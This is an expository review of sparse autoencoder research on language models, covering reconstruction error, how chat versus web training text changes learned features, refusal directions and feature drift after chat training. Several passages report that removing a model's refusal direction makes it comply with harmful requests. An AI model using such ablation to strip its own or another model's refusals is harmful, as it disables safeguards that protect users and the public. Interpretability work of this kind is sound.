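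Some representations may not lie in a plane or any other small set of directions. Engels and colleagues mention work by Csordás and others that found "onion-like" features of this sort in recurrent neural networks trained on artificial tasks. A sparse sum of directions describes such a representation poorly, so an SAE would leave much of it in the reconstruction error.

### Taking the reconstruction error apart

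Engels and colleagues call the error the "dark matter" of SAEs, and they investigated how much of it consists of features that the SAE has not learned. They used two sets of public SAEs: Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public dataset, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

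Their approach depends on a simple observation about missing features. If an SAE has no feature for some direction, and that direction is at right angles to the ones it does have, the error contains exactly the part of the activation along the missing direction. A fixed matrix can compute that part from the activation, so a linear regression from activation to error should find it. Mistakes that the SAE makes with features it already has are different. It may give a feature the wrong strength or fail to activate it, and these mistakes depend on thresholds that no fixed matrix can reproduce. Engels and colleagues write the error as a sum:

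x − x̂ = absent features + dense part + introduced error

The introduced error comes from the SAE's own mistakes. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as random noise or the onion-like features.

For each SAE, they first fitted a linear regression that predicts the squared length of the error from the activation. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, and did best in the middle layers and worse in the first and last few. This is what we would expect if the error were mostly a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are either off or on at a fixed strength. If a feature has strength s when it is on, its squared strength is s² when on and 0 when off, which in both cases is s times its strength. The total squared length is then a weighted sum of strengths, which a linear regression can compute. Simpler predictors, such as the token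 or the length of the activation, did worse except in the first few layers.

The direction of the error was harder to predict than its size. A linear regression from the activation to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and explained less for wider SAEs and those with more active features per token. Shrinkage could account for only part of this. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if that were the only cause, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1, and it was around 0.5.

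The regression splits the error into the part it predicts, called the linear error, and the remainder, called the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. In the other layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total FVU as the width W increases:

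FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The nonlinear part of the error was about 0.122 at every width. The second term of the formula shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the paper attributes it to absent features that a wider SAE would learn. The constant, 0.186, is the error that the curve predicts would remain at any width. Subtracting the nonlinear 0.122 leaves 0.064 of linear error that extra width doesn't remove. The table gives the fitted curve's values at three widths.

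| Width | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |

Absent features make up about 40% of the error in the smallest of these SAEs and about 15% in the largest, which is 64 times as wide. Each doubling of the width removes about a fifth of what is still absent, so halving it requires a dictionary nearly nine times as wide.

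### How far "absent features" can be trusted

Engels and colleagues did not identify any specific missing concept in the SAE error. They infer that part of the error is probably absent features because that part shrinks as SAEs get wider, and wider SAEs learn more features. Their estimate of how much of the error is absent features also depends on the constant in the fitted curve, which describes widths far beyond any they tested. If the curve eventually fell to 0.122 instead of 0.186, all of the linear error would count as absent features, and their share at 16,384 features would be 0.189 instead of 0.125.

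They tested whether the method can separate the parts of an error when the answer is known. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, since these are by construction sparse sums of known features. Then they hid some of the features and added random noise either to the activations, to imitate the dense part, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. But when they built the artificial activations from 100,000 random directions instead of an SAE's own features, the method failed even with no noise added. The method therefore works on data that resemble SAE output, but whether real activations resemble it closely enough is disputed.

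A rough calculation suggests that most of the absent share does not come from concepts as rare as a London borough. Leaving out a concept with strength 10 that occurs on one token in 10 million adds 100 divided by 10 million, or 0.00001, to the average squared error. If the model's activations have an average squared length of 4,096, this adds about 2.4 billionths to the FVU, so it would take some 50 million such concepts to add up to 0.125. The absent features in the table are therefore more likely to be ones that a dictionary of 16,384 features narrowly fails to cover, such as moderately common phrases and topics. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would also most likely not occur at all in the 247,000 activations that Engels and colleagues studied.

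The same caution applies to another of their results. They multiplied a small SAE's error on each token by a constant to predict a larger SAE's error. The predictions were good, though less so the further apart the two SAEs were in width. Larger SAEs therefore mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, but by less. When the researchers split each token's error into a linear and a nonlinear part, the linear part shrank with width and the nonlinear part hardly changed. These results don't rule out that wider dictionaries gain features for rare concepts. A new concept should cause a sudden improvement on the tokens where it appears, but if the concept is rare, those tokens are too few to affect the overall fit. An SAE could acquire features for a thousand more place names without visibly changing the result.

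### What the nonlinear error contains

If the nonlinear error consisted only of the SAE's own mistakes, it would contain no missing concepts. Engels and colleagues ran several tests relevant to this possibility.

They first repeated the regression on size separately for the two parts of the error, across 329 SAEs. The length of the nonlinear part was notably harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear part. By the argument about on-and-off features, this suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

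They then trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. The errors came from a single SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which had about 16,000 features and linear and nonlinear errors of about equal size. After roughly 100 million tokens, the FVU was about 0.54 for the SAE trained on the linear error and about 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 random features from each new SAE, then used it to predict where the feature would be active. The features from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

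Both differences are in the same direction, but they are small. An FVU of 0.59 means that an SAE could describe about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error with sparse features, and those features were only slightly less interpretable than the others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that one part of the error holds all the missing concepts. The paper's simulations also suggest some leakage between the two parts, since adding noise to the activations slightly raised the estimate of introduced error.

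Engels and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the nonlinear error, and the results give some evidence about where it comes from. First, they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features on each token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a poor choice among existing features doesn't seem to be the main cause. Second, they tried to predict the nonlinear error from SAE reconstructions. The reconstruction at the same layer predicted about half of it, although they warn that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction. Reconstructions from the parts of the network just before that layer predicted 4% to 14%.

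Examining the error would not reveal concepts lost in other ways. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, absorption left the reconstruction error at zero, and the four features for the days of the week also leave no error. A dictionary can therefore have a small error and still lack many of the features a person would look for.

### Does the error harm the model more than its size suggests?

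When researchers replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, any damage to the model's predictions comes from losing the reconstruction error. If that error contained something especially important to the model, the damage should be greater than the size of the error would suggest.

In 2024, according to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He called SAE errors "pathological". Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel then questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions mostly points where the model rarely has any activity. When Heimersheim and Mendel instead used the difference between two random activations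 as the direction, the reconstruction no longer did more damage.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) followed this up in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They moved the activation by increasing distances along the direction of an SAE's error and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. For ordinary SAEs, the shift was small at first and then rose steadily, much as it did for their improved random baseline. For SAEs trained end to end, which are rewarded for preserving the model's output instead of its activations, the shift stayed very small up to a distance of around 50 and then rose sharply. Such SAEs can make large errors in directions that the model barely responds to.

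Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, gradually moved one activation towards another and noted the point at which the model's output changed abruptly. They then repeated the experiment, replacing the target with its SAE reconstruction. The results were almost identical, but the change came slightly later with reconstructions, which the researchers read as a sign of some lost information.

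Engels and colleagues' own measurements, on the much larger Gemma 2 9B, fit the less alarming view. When they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, it restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more than its share. So the errors seem to harm the model about as much as other realistic changes of equal size. They still do harm, because a missing concept is a piece of real activation, and removing it should do about as much damage as removing any other piece. The averages are also a poor guide to a particular prompt, where the missing piece may be the one the answer depends on.

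A small error also doesn't guarantee that the features explain the model's behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks: copying text, matching verbs to their subjects and identifying who receives something in a sentence. For each task, it correlates the SAE's FVU with two measures of how badly the features' separate effects predict their joint effect, across 1,800 combinations of prompt and SAE. The correlations were all between −0.11 and 0.03. A score based directly on how the features' effects combine did better, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43.

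### The error in circuit studies

Anyone who uses features to trace how a model reaches an answer has to decide what to do with the error. Leaving it out changes the model's behaviour, and the explanation would then be of a slightly damaged model. The usual solution, which Chanin and colleagues take from work on sparse feature circuits by Samuel Marks and others, is to add the error back. The activation becomes

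x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error on that token. With every feature left as it was, the sum is exactly the original activation, and the model's output doesn't change. To test a feature, researchers set its strength to zero in x̂, keep ε fixed, and see what happens to the output. In the diagram of the circuit, ε appears as a separate error node next to the features. Researchers can measure its effect on the answer in the same way, by setting it to zero.

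The error node accounts for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, but it has no label. Suppose a model answers a question about Camden and the dictionary has features for London and for local government but none for Camden. The circuit would show those two features contributing to the answer, and whatever the model represents about Camden in particular would pass through the error node. From the node's effect, a researcher could tell that something outside the dictionary matters to this answer, but not what it is. If the concept had been absorbed into another feature instead, the error node might have no effect, and the circuit would look complete.

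Engels and colleagues describe these error nodes as large noise terms that make circuits harder to interpret. On the SAE they tested, reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error, so a researcher could trace only that much of an error node back to labelled features. A researcher could test whether the error contains a particular concept by training a linear probe on the error alone, which takes labelled examples of the concept, or by retraining the SAE on text that mentions the concept more often and checking whether the error on it shrinks.

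## How does training on chat text instead of web text change the features found?

Most SAEs are trained on web pages and similar documents, but people mostly use language models as assistants, and much of the behaviour that safety researchers want to inspect happens only in conversations. If an SAE learns features only for concepts that are common in its training text, one trained on web text should lack features for things that happen only in chats.

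In 2024, four interpretability researchers tested this on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, by changing only the SAE's training text. This let them separate the effect of a concept being rare in that text from the effect of it being weak in the model, which the Claude study could not do. Their test concept was refusal, where the model declines a user's request.

### The refusal direction

Andy Arditi and others had shown earlier that year that a single direction in activation space has a strong influence on whether a chat model refuses. To compute it, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation on the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

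r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

By the last token, the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its reply. Arditi and others found that removing this direction makes the model refuse less, and that adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

The direction r is a convenient target because the researchers, unlike those in the borough study, knew it in advance and knew that it affected behaviour. They could therefore calculate how well a dictionary reproduced it.

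The team used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They passed the activations through an SAE and computed the same difference from its reconstructions. The decoder's offset is the same on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

r̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and cᵢ is how much more strongly that feature activates, on average, on harmful requests than on harmless ones. If the dictionary has a feature for refusal, r̂ should be close to r, and one or two terms should make up most of r̂.

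A weakness of the target r is that it contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including their topics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with a related direction in Qwen3-1.7B, which tracks whether the model declines a question because it doesn't know the answer. The plain difference of averages picked up the topics of the questions, while a trained probe mostly picked up the words that open a refusal. So a dictionary might reproduce some of r just by having good features for weapons or drugs.

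### Two dictionaries for one model

The team trained two SAEs on the residual stream at layer 13 of the model's 24 layers. Each had 32,768 features and used an L1 penalty and 400 million tokens of training text. They trained one on the Pile, here called web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations between people and various chatbots. They put both texts into the model's chat format, wrapping each Pile document as though a user had sent it as an instruction, as Lieberum and colleagues had done.

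They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text. The last column is the increase in the model's own prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| SAE's training text | Tested on | Features per token (L0) | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
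| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

Each SAE explained six or seven percentage points more variance than the other on the kind of text it was trained on. On chats, the web SAE used about a third more features per token than the chat SAE and still left 30% more variance unexplained. These averages come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens for each test.

The gap was much larger for refusal, where the chat SAE's version of r was considerably closer to the real one. The team also took the features with the largest coefficients, refitted their weights by linear regression, and measured how much of r remained unexplained as they added features. It took more than 32 web SAE features to explain more of r than one chat SAE feature did.

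They then read the passages, from about 4 million tokens of chat, that most activated the top three features of each dictionary. The coefficients are the cᵢ in the formula for r̂.

| SAE's training text | Coefficient | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.55 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request |
| Chats | 0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
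| Chats | −0.79 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Web text | 1.18 | Formatting tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks and some formatting tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |

Both SAEs had a feature for the end of a harmless request, but only the chat SAE had a clear one for the end of a harmful request. The web SAE's most refusal-like feature was active on harmful words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the team thought it probably represented mentions of harm in general. They also found that the chat SAE's best single feature was better than the web SAE's at changing how often the model refused.

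Someone searching the web dictionary for refusal would therefore have found a feature for mentions of harm. This feature is easy to mistake for a refusal feature because it is active on most of the prompts that the model refuses.

The team's explanation is that web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains anyone asking an assistant for help with them. As an invented example, suppose that a request and its reply together take up 300 tokens and that one request in 50 is harmful. One token in 15,000 would then end a harmful request, which by the frequency rule from the Claude study is common enough for a dictionary of 32,768 features to represent. In documents wrapped as instructions, such tokens might be thousands of times rarer.

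The result also rules out a weak representation in the model as the reason the SAE missed this concept, since training the SAE on different text would not have fixed that.

An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reproduced r better than the web SAE did, with a quarter of the training text. This suggests that the requests mattered more than the replies, which makes sense for a direction measured at the end of the request. The same may not hold for concepts that appear while the assistant is writing.

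### The text or the model

The team trained two more SAEs on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B before its chat training, using the same tokens and formatting, which let them compare the effect of the text with the effect of the model. They again used the chat model's refusal direction as the target.

The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reproduced r better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. It also had a single feature more closely aligned with r than any feature in the web SAE. So for this concept, the SAE's training text mattered more than whether its activations came from the model under study. This is plausible because base models already refuse some requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting these refusals.

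The team called this work an interim report. It covers one very small model and one type of SAE at one sparsity setting. With only one SAE per condition, the team couldn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the random seed. The gap of more than 32 features to one is probably too large to be due entirely to chance, but a second web SAE might have done somewhat better or worse. The team also did not test whether a much wider web SAE would have found the missing feature.

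### Formatting tokens

A chat model reads a conversation through a template whose special tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. The tokens that end a user's turn are the same in every conversation, so any difference between their activations comes from what the user wrote before them. They are therefore a natural place to look for the model's summary of a request. For this reason, Joad and colleagues read activations at the token just before the reply and describe this as the model's decision state.

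The Qwen1.5 web SAE was trained on these tokens, because the team wrapped every document in the chat format. But the tokens came after encyclopedia articles and computer code, where there was little about a request to summarise. SAEs trained on plain web text, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, aren't trained on these tokens at all.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, measured how badly different SAEs reconstruct special tokens. They trained SAEs on several Llama and Qwen chat models in three ways:

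- on the Pile, joined together and cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens;
- on chat data, joined and cut in the same way;
- on the same chat data, with each conversation passed through the model separately. They call this method FAST, for Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training.

The table gives the error on special tokens for SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a multiple of the FAST error, converted from the base-2 logarithms in the paper.

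| Type of SAE | Pile in blocks | Chats in blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | about 23 | about 1.8 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 54 | about 3.2 | 1 |

Switching to chat text produced most of the improvement, reducing the error on special tokens by a factor of 13 for the L1 SAE and 17 for the JumpReLU SAE. Processing conversations separately then reduced it by a further factor of two or three.

Special tokens are a small share of a conversation, so this difference barely shows in averages over all tokens. For an L1 SAE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the error over all tokens was about 20% higher after training on the Pile than with FAST, and only 2% higher after training on chats in blocks. The paper's abstract gives the special-token error for Qwen2.5-7B as though it were the overall error, which makes the method's improvement look larger than it is on ordinary text.

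For anyone looking for refusal, though, special tokens matter more than the average, because that is where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

### One conversation at a time

The usual practice of joining documents into blocks comes from pretraining, where it uses hardware efficiently. But a language model's attention can draw on every earlier token in the block. If a question about tax law follows a conversation about cooking, the activations for the tax question contain traces of the cooking conversation. An SAE trained on these activations has to reconstruct those traces too, and may use some of its features to do so.

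Li and colleagues argue that this does little harm in base models, where stray context may even help the SAE learn broad patterns, but that it interferes with learning how a chat model connects an instruction to its response. To test how interpretable the features were, they had GPT-4o score each one from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions), based on the five passages on which it was most active. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of features scored 4 or 5 with FAST, compared with 10.2% for chats in blocks and 7.0% for the Pile. On the 3B version of Qwen2.5, 23.5% did with FAST and under 11% with each of the other two.

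Switching to chat text accounted for most of the improvement on special tokens, but only about three of the 14 percentage points gained in interpretable features on Llama. The other 11 points came from keeping conversations apart.

FAST allowed conversations of up to 8,192 tokens, so its advantage could have come simply from giving the model more context. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and the error barely changed. Only about 3% of conversations were longer than this limit.

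They also ran FAST with 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of each conversation. This made the training updates noisier during the first 100 steps, as the explanation predicts. They measured noise by dividing the squared length of the average update by the variance of the updates, so a higher value means a more consistent direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this value started at 0.50 for FAST and about 0.25 for the two block methods, and by step 100 the gap had narrowed to 0.37 against 0.24. This is good evidence that unrelated context disturbs early training, but weak evidence about which features the finished SAE has.

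Even with FAST, nearly four-fifths of the features on Llama scored 3 or lower. Each SAE had only about 41 million tokens of training text, a tenth of what the Qwen1.5 SAEs had. A higher share of interpretable features also doesn't guarantee better coverage, because a dictionary could have twice as many clear features as another and still lack one for harmful requests.

### Refusal features in dictionaries trained on web text

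If chat text were necessary, nobody should find refusal features in a dictionary trained without it. Several groups have.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training text was 5 to 9 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. To find a refusal feature, they gave the model an example in which a user asks for help with hacking and the assistant declines. They kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the example and chose the one that most effectively made the model refuse.

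In the 4B model, strengthening this feature raised the refusal rate from 69% to 95% on the unsafe prompts in one test set, and from 3% to 52% on the safe prompts. The feature therefore seems to promote refusal whether or not the request is harmful.

This contradicts the Qwen1.5 result less directly than it might seem. He and colleagues looked for features active on the words of the refusal, while the chat SAE's best features were active earlier, at the end of the request. Web text contains many apologies and refusals, so an SAE could learn a feature for the wording of a refusal from it. A feature for the moment after a harmful request is harder to learn from text without requests. The Qwen3 SAEs were also trained on at least 12 times as much text, and He and colleagues trained no chat-text SAE for comparison.

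*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on about 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents passed through the GPT-4o base model. The researchers then applied it to conversations with further-trained versions of the model. The SAE has 64 times as many features as the Qwen1.5 dictionaries and was trained on 340 times as much text. If conversation-like material is rare in web text but not absent, an SAE trained at that scale is far more likely to learn features for it.

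Smaller public SAEs can be useful too. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs trained on base models to study the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found separate sets of features for harm and for refusal.

Studies may differ in whether they accept several features or require one. A member of the Qwen1.5 team first noticed the problem in a Gemma Scope SAE, where the refusal direction was spread over many features. Joad and colleagues, who also used Gemma Scope, added up refusal-related features weighted by their strength and got a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 to the refusal directions they had measured. These results can both occur in the same kind of dictionary if several features represent refusal together.

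### What a dictionary trained on chats loses

A dictionary trained on chats works less well on other text. On web text, the chat SAE for Qwen1.5 explained 74.2% of the variance, compared with 80.8% for the web SAE, and its reconstructions raised the model's loss by more than twice as much (0.616 against 0.280). The gap was smaller on chats, where the web SAE raised the loss by about 29% more than the chat SAE did. The web SAE probably transfers better because web text covers a wider range of subjects and formats than conversations with a chatbot.

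These averages don't identify which concepts the chat dictionary lacked. Comparing two dictionaries feature by feature can get closer. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* does this for GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 12,288 features trained on four public text datasets, none of them chat. Three are broad collections of the kind used for pretraining, and the fourth, TinyStories, consists of simple synthetic stories. The study counts a feature as shared if its decoder direction is close enough to that of at least one feature in the other dictionary.

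| What differs between the two SAEs | Shared features |
|---|---|
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories or OpenWebText | 15% |
| RedPajama or OpenWebText | 24% |
| RedPajama or the Pile | 29% |
| Only the random seed | about 55% |

Changing the training text changed the features more than changing the seed, the sparsity (33% to 56% of features shared) or the type of SAE (43% to 60%). Even dictionaries trained on the Pile and RedPajama, both general collections, shared less than a third of their features. The real overlap may be lower, since several features in one dictionary could match the same feature in the other.

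Low matching rates can arise without any change in the kind of text, so we can't conclude that a dictionary trained on RedPajama lacks 71% of the concepts in one trained on the Pile. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of FineWeb and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference SAE, and with 50 million, 29% did. Their test was stricter than the one used for GPT-2 because it required a one-to-one match, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

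The SAEs trained on less text still reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and their single features were about as good at detecting a set of test concepts. So a concept can have a feature in both dictionaries even if those features don't match closely. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' theoretical analysis, which guarantees matching features only under strict conditions, including that there is a single best dictionary.

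They also found that, within a single body of text, choosing activations that were far apart from one another instead of at random made features easier to label in 79% of comparisons but made reconstructions worse. Training on chats involves the same kind of trade-off. Both methods give the SAE more examples of some things and fewer of others, and its average reconstruction of ordinary text gets worse.

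A direct test of which concepts are lost by training on chat text would be to search both dictionaries for concepts that are common on the web but rare in conversations, such as particular legal phrases or programming formats. The Qwen1.5 experiment made this kind of comparison for a concept that is more common in chats, so its 32-to-1 result doesn't show how many web concepts the chat dictionary lost.

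### Is refusal one direction?

The Qwen1.5 experiment treats refusal as a single target, but models decline requests for many reasons. The request may seem dangerous, or the model may be unable to do what the user asks or lack the information it needs.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The prompts to be refused include requests for help with crime, hate speech, requests for something the model can't produce, and questions too incomplete to answer. For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals caused by a lack of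 ability or information.

At a cosine similarity of 0.5, each direction accounts for only a quarter of the other's squared length. The kinds of refusal may differ even more than this suggests, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same average from each set makes the resulting directions more similar, even if the refusals have nothing in common.

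Despite these differences, strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at similar rates. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Weakening the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. A single direction can therefore be enough to make a model refuse without being responsible for all its refusals.

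For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 SAE features whose frequency differed most between refused and accepted prompts. In the layer 20 SAE, which has 16,384 features, 517 appeared on all 11 lists. They describe these as a shared core, with further features specific to certain subjects or styles. The core may be partly a product of the method, since a list of 1,000 can include features only modestly connected to refusal. Many of the most widely shared features concerned harmful or illegal content, while some of the specific ones concerned requests for visual art or audio transcription.

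*Minionese* (2026) summarises research by Tom Wollschläger and others, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. It also describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and at an earlier token. The Qwen1.5 experiment derived its refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so that direction mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* leaves open whether its direction for not knowing an answer is the same as the one for safety.

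The chat SAE's best feature for refusal marked the end of a *harmful* request, and the team never tested whether the same dictionary could find the model declining to transcribe audio. A feature's label can also depend on the prompts used to label it. Joad and colleagues found that several of the shared features received labels about harm with one set of prompts and labels about the model's abilities with another. Someone who searches labels for "can't do this task" could miss a feature that is active on requests the model can't fulfil, because whoever labelled it had only looked at harmful ones.

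## Does a chat model need a different dictionary from its base model?

The refusal experiments showed what happens when an SAE's training text changes, but the model can change too. Training a base model to act as an assistant alters its weights, so the same words produce different activations. An SAE can only learn directions that occur in the activations it is trained on. If chat training created an entirely new concept, the concept's frequency p in the base model's activations would be zero, and the base model's dictionary would have no feature for it even if the SAE were wider or trained on more text.

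This matters in practice because many public SAEs are for base models, while most people want to understand chat models.

### Using one model's dictionary on the other

Some of the researchers behind the refusal experiment had tested this earlier in 2024. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models (Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B). They trained every SAE on residual stream activations from a middle layer, using text from the Pile. They then replaced each model's activations with the other version's SAE's reconstructions of them and measured how well the model still predicted the next token.

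For Mistral and Qwen, SAEs trained on the base model worked on the chat model, and vice versa. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the base SAE damaged predictions hardly more than the chat SAE did, though it used more features per token. Both SAEs reconstructed activations less well on the chat model's replies to about 50 instructions than on text from the Pile, but the base SAE again came close to the chat SAE.

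The SAEs for Gemma 2B did not transfer between its base and chat versions. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference between the two versions' weights, which Tom Lieberum had found. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it. Its comparison of individual features suggests that some may carry over in Gemma 2B even though the SAE as a whole performs poorly.

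Transfer also failed on tokens whose activation vectors were unusually long, mostly the marker at the start of a text and some line breaks. These were only about 0.2% of tokens in Mistral's chat version, but their errors were so large that Kissane and colleagues left them out of most of their averages. Chat templates consist largely of special markers and line breaks, so excluding even these few tokens could hide failures at the positions that matter most for refusal.

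A small amount of further training fixed this problem. The researchers trained the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile. It then reconstructed activations, including those with large norms, about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. They didn't check whether its features were equally easy to interpret.

These results show that the two versions' activations are mostly alike, but as averages they say little about individual rare concepts.

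### The same features on different inputs

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate. The SAE stays the same, but chat training moves the activation on a token from x_base to x_chat. If wᵢ is a feature's row in the encoder matrix, this changes the encoder's value for that feature by wᵢ · (x_chat − x_base). A large enough change can turn the feature on or off. The researchers call this feature drift.

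They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each. Testing an SAE on chats instead of web text raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. So the text mattered more than the model, as it had in the refusal experiment. The FVU hardly rose for the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in those models' pretraining data.

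To look for drift, they ran the base and chat versions on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, 10% to 50% of the features active in at least one version were active in both. Since these SAEs activate 100 features per token, the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

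This is good evidence that the active features change, but it comes only from tokens chosen because the activations differed. It also doesn't rule out new concepts, since the SAE's error could contain a concept that has no feature. On the same tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 30% to 70% as large as the squared distance between the two versions' activations.

The strongest evidence for drift concerns refusal. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B's chat version from 64 features of the base model's dictionary. They chose the features that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests, first using the chat model's activations and then using the base model's. The two sets had only five features in common.

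They tested each rebuilt direction in the chat model, by removing it on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones.

| Activations used to choose the 64 features | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

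Removing the direction built from the chat model's choices worked as well as removing the real refusal direction. The base dictionary therefore contains features that the chat model uses to refuse, and most of them do not respond to harmful requests in the base model.

But a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be in features the researchers didn't select, or in no feature at all. If no feature contains it, the cause could be that the SAE was trained on web text, which was enough to hide refusal in Qwen1.5. The base model also received its requests without the chat template, so some of the difference between the two sets of features may come from formatting instead of chat training.

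### Labels written for the wrong model

Drift can make a label wrong without any change to the dictionary. Suppose a feature is active in the base model on safety warnings for household chemicals, and someone labels it accordingly. After chat training, the same feature might also activate at the end of requests for help making poison. Anyone reading a chat through these labels would see a feature for product warnings and could easily dismiss it. Someone searching the labels for "harmful request" would find nothing, although this feature responds to such requests.

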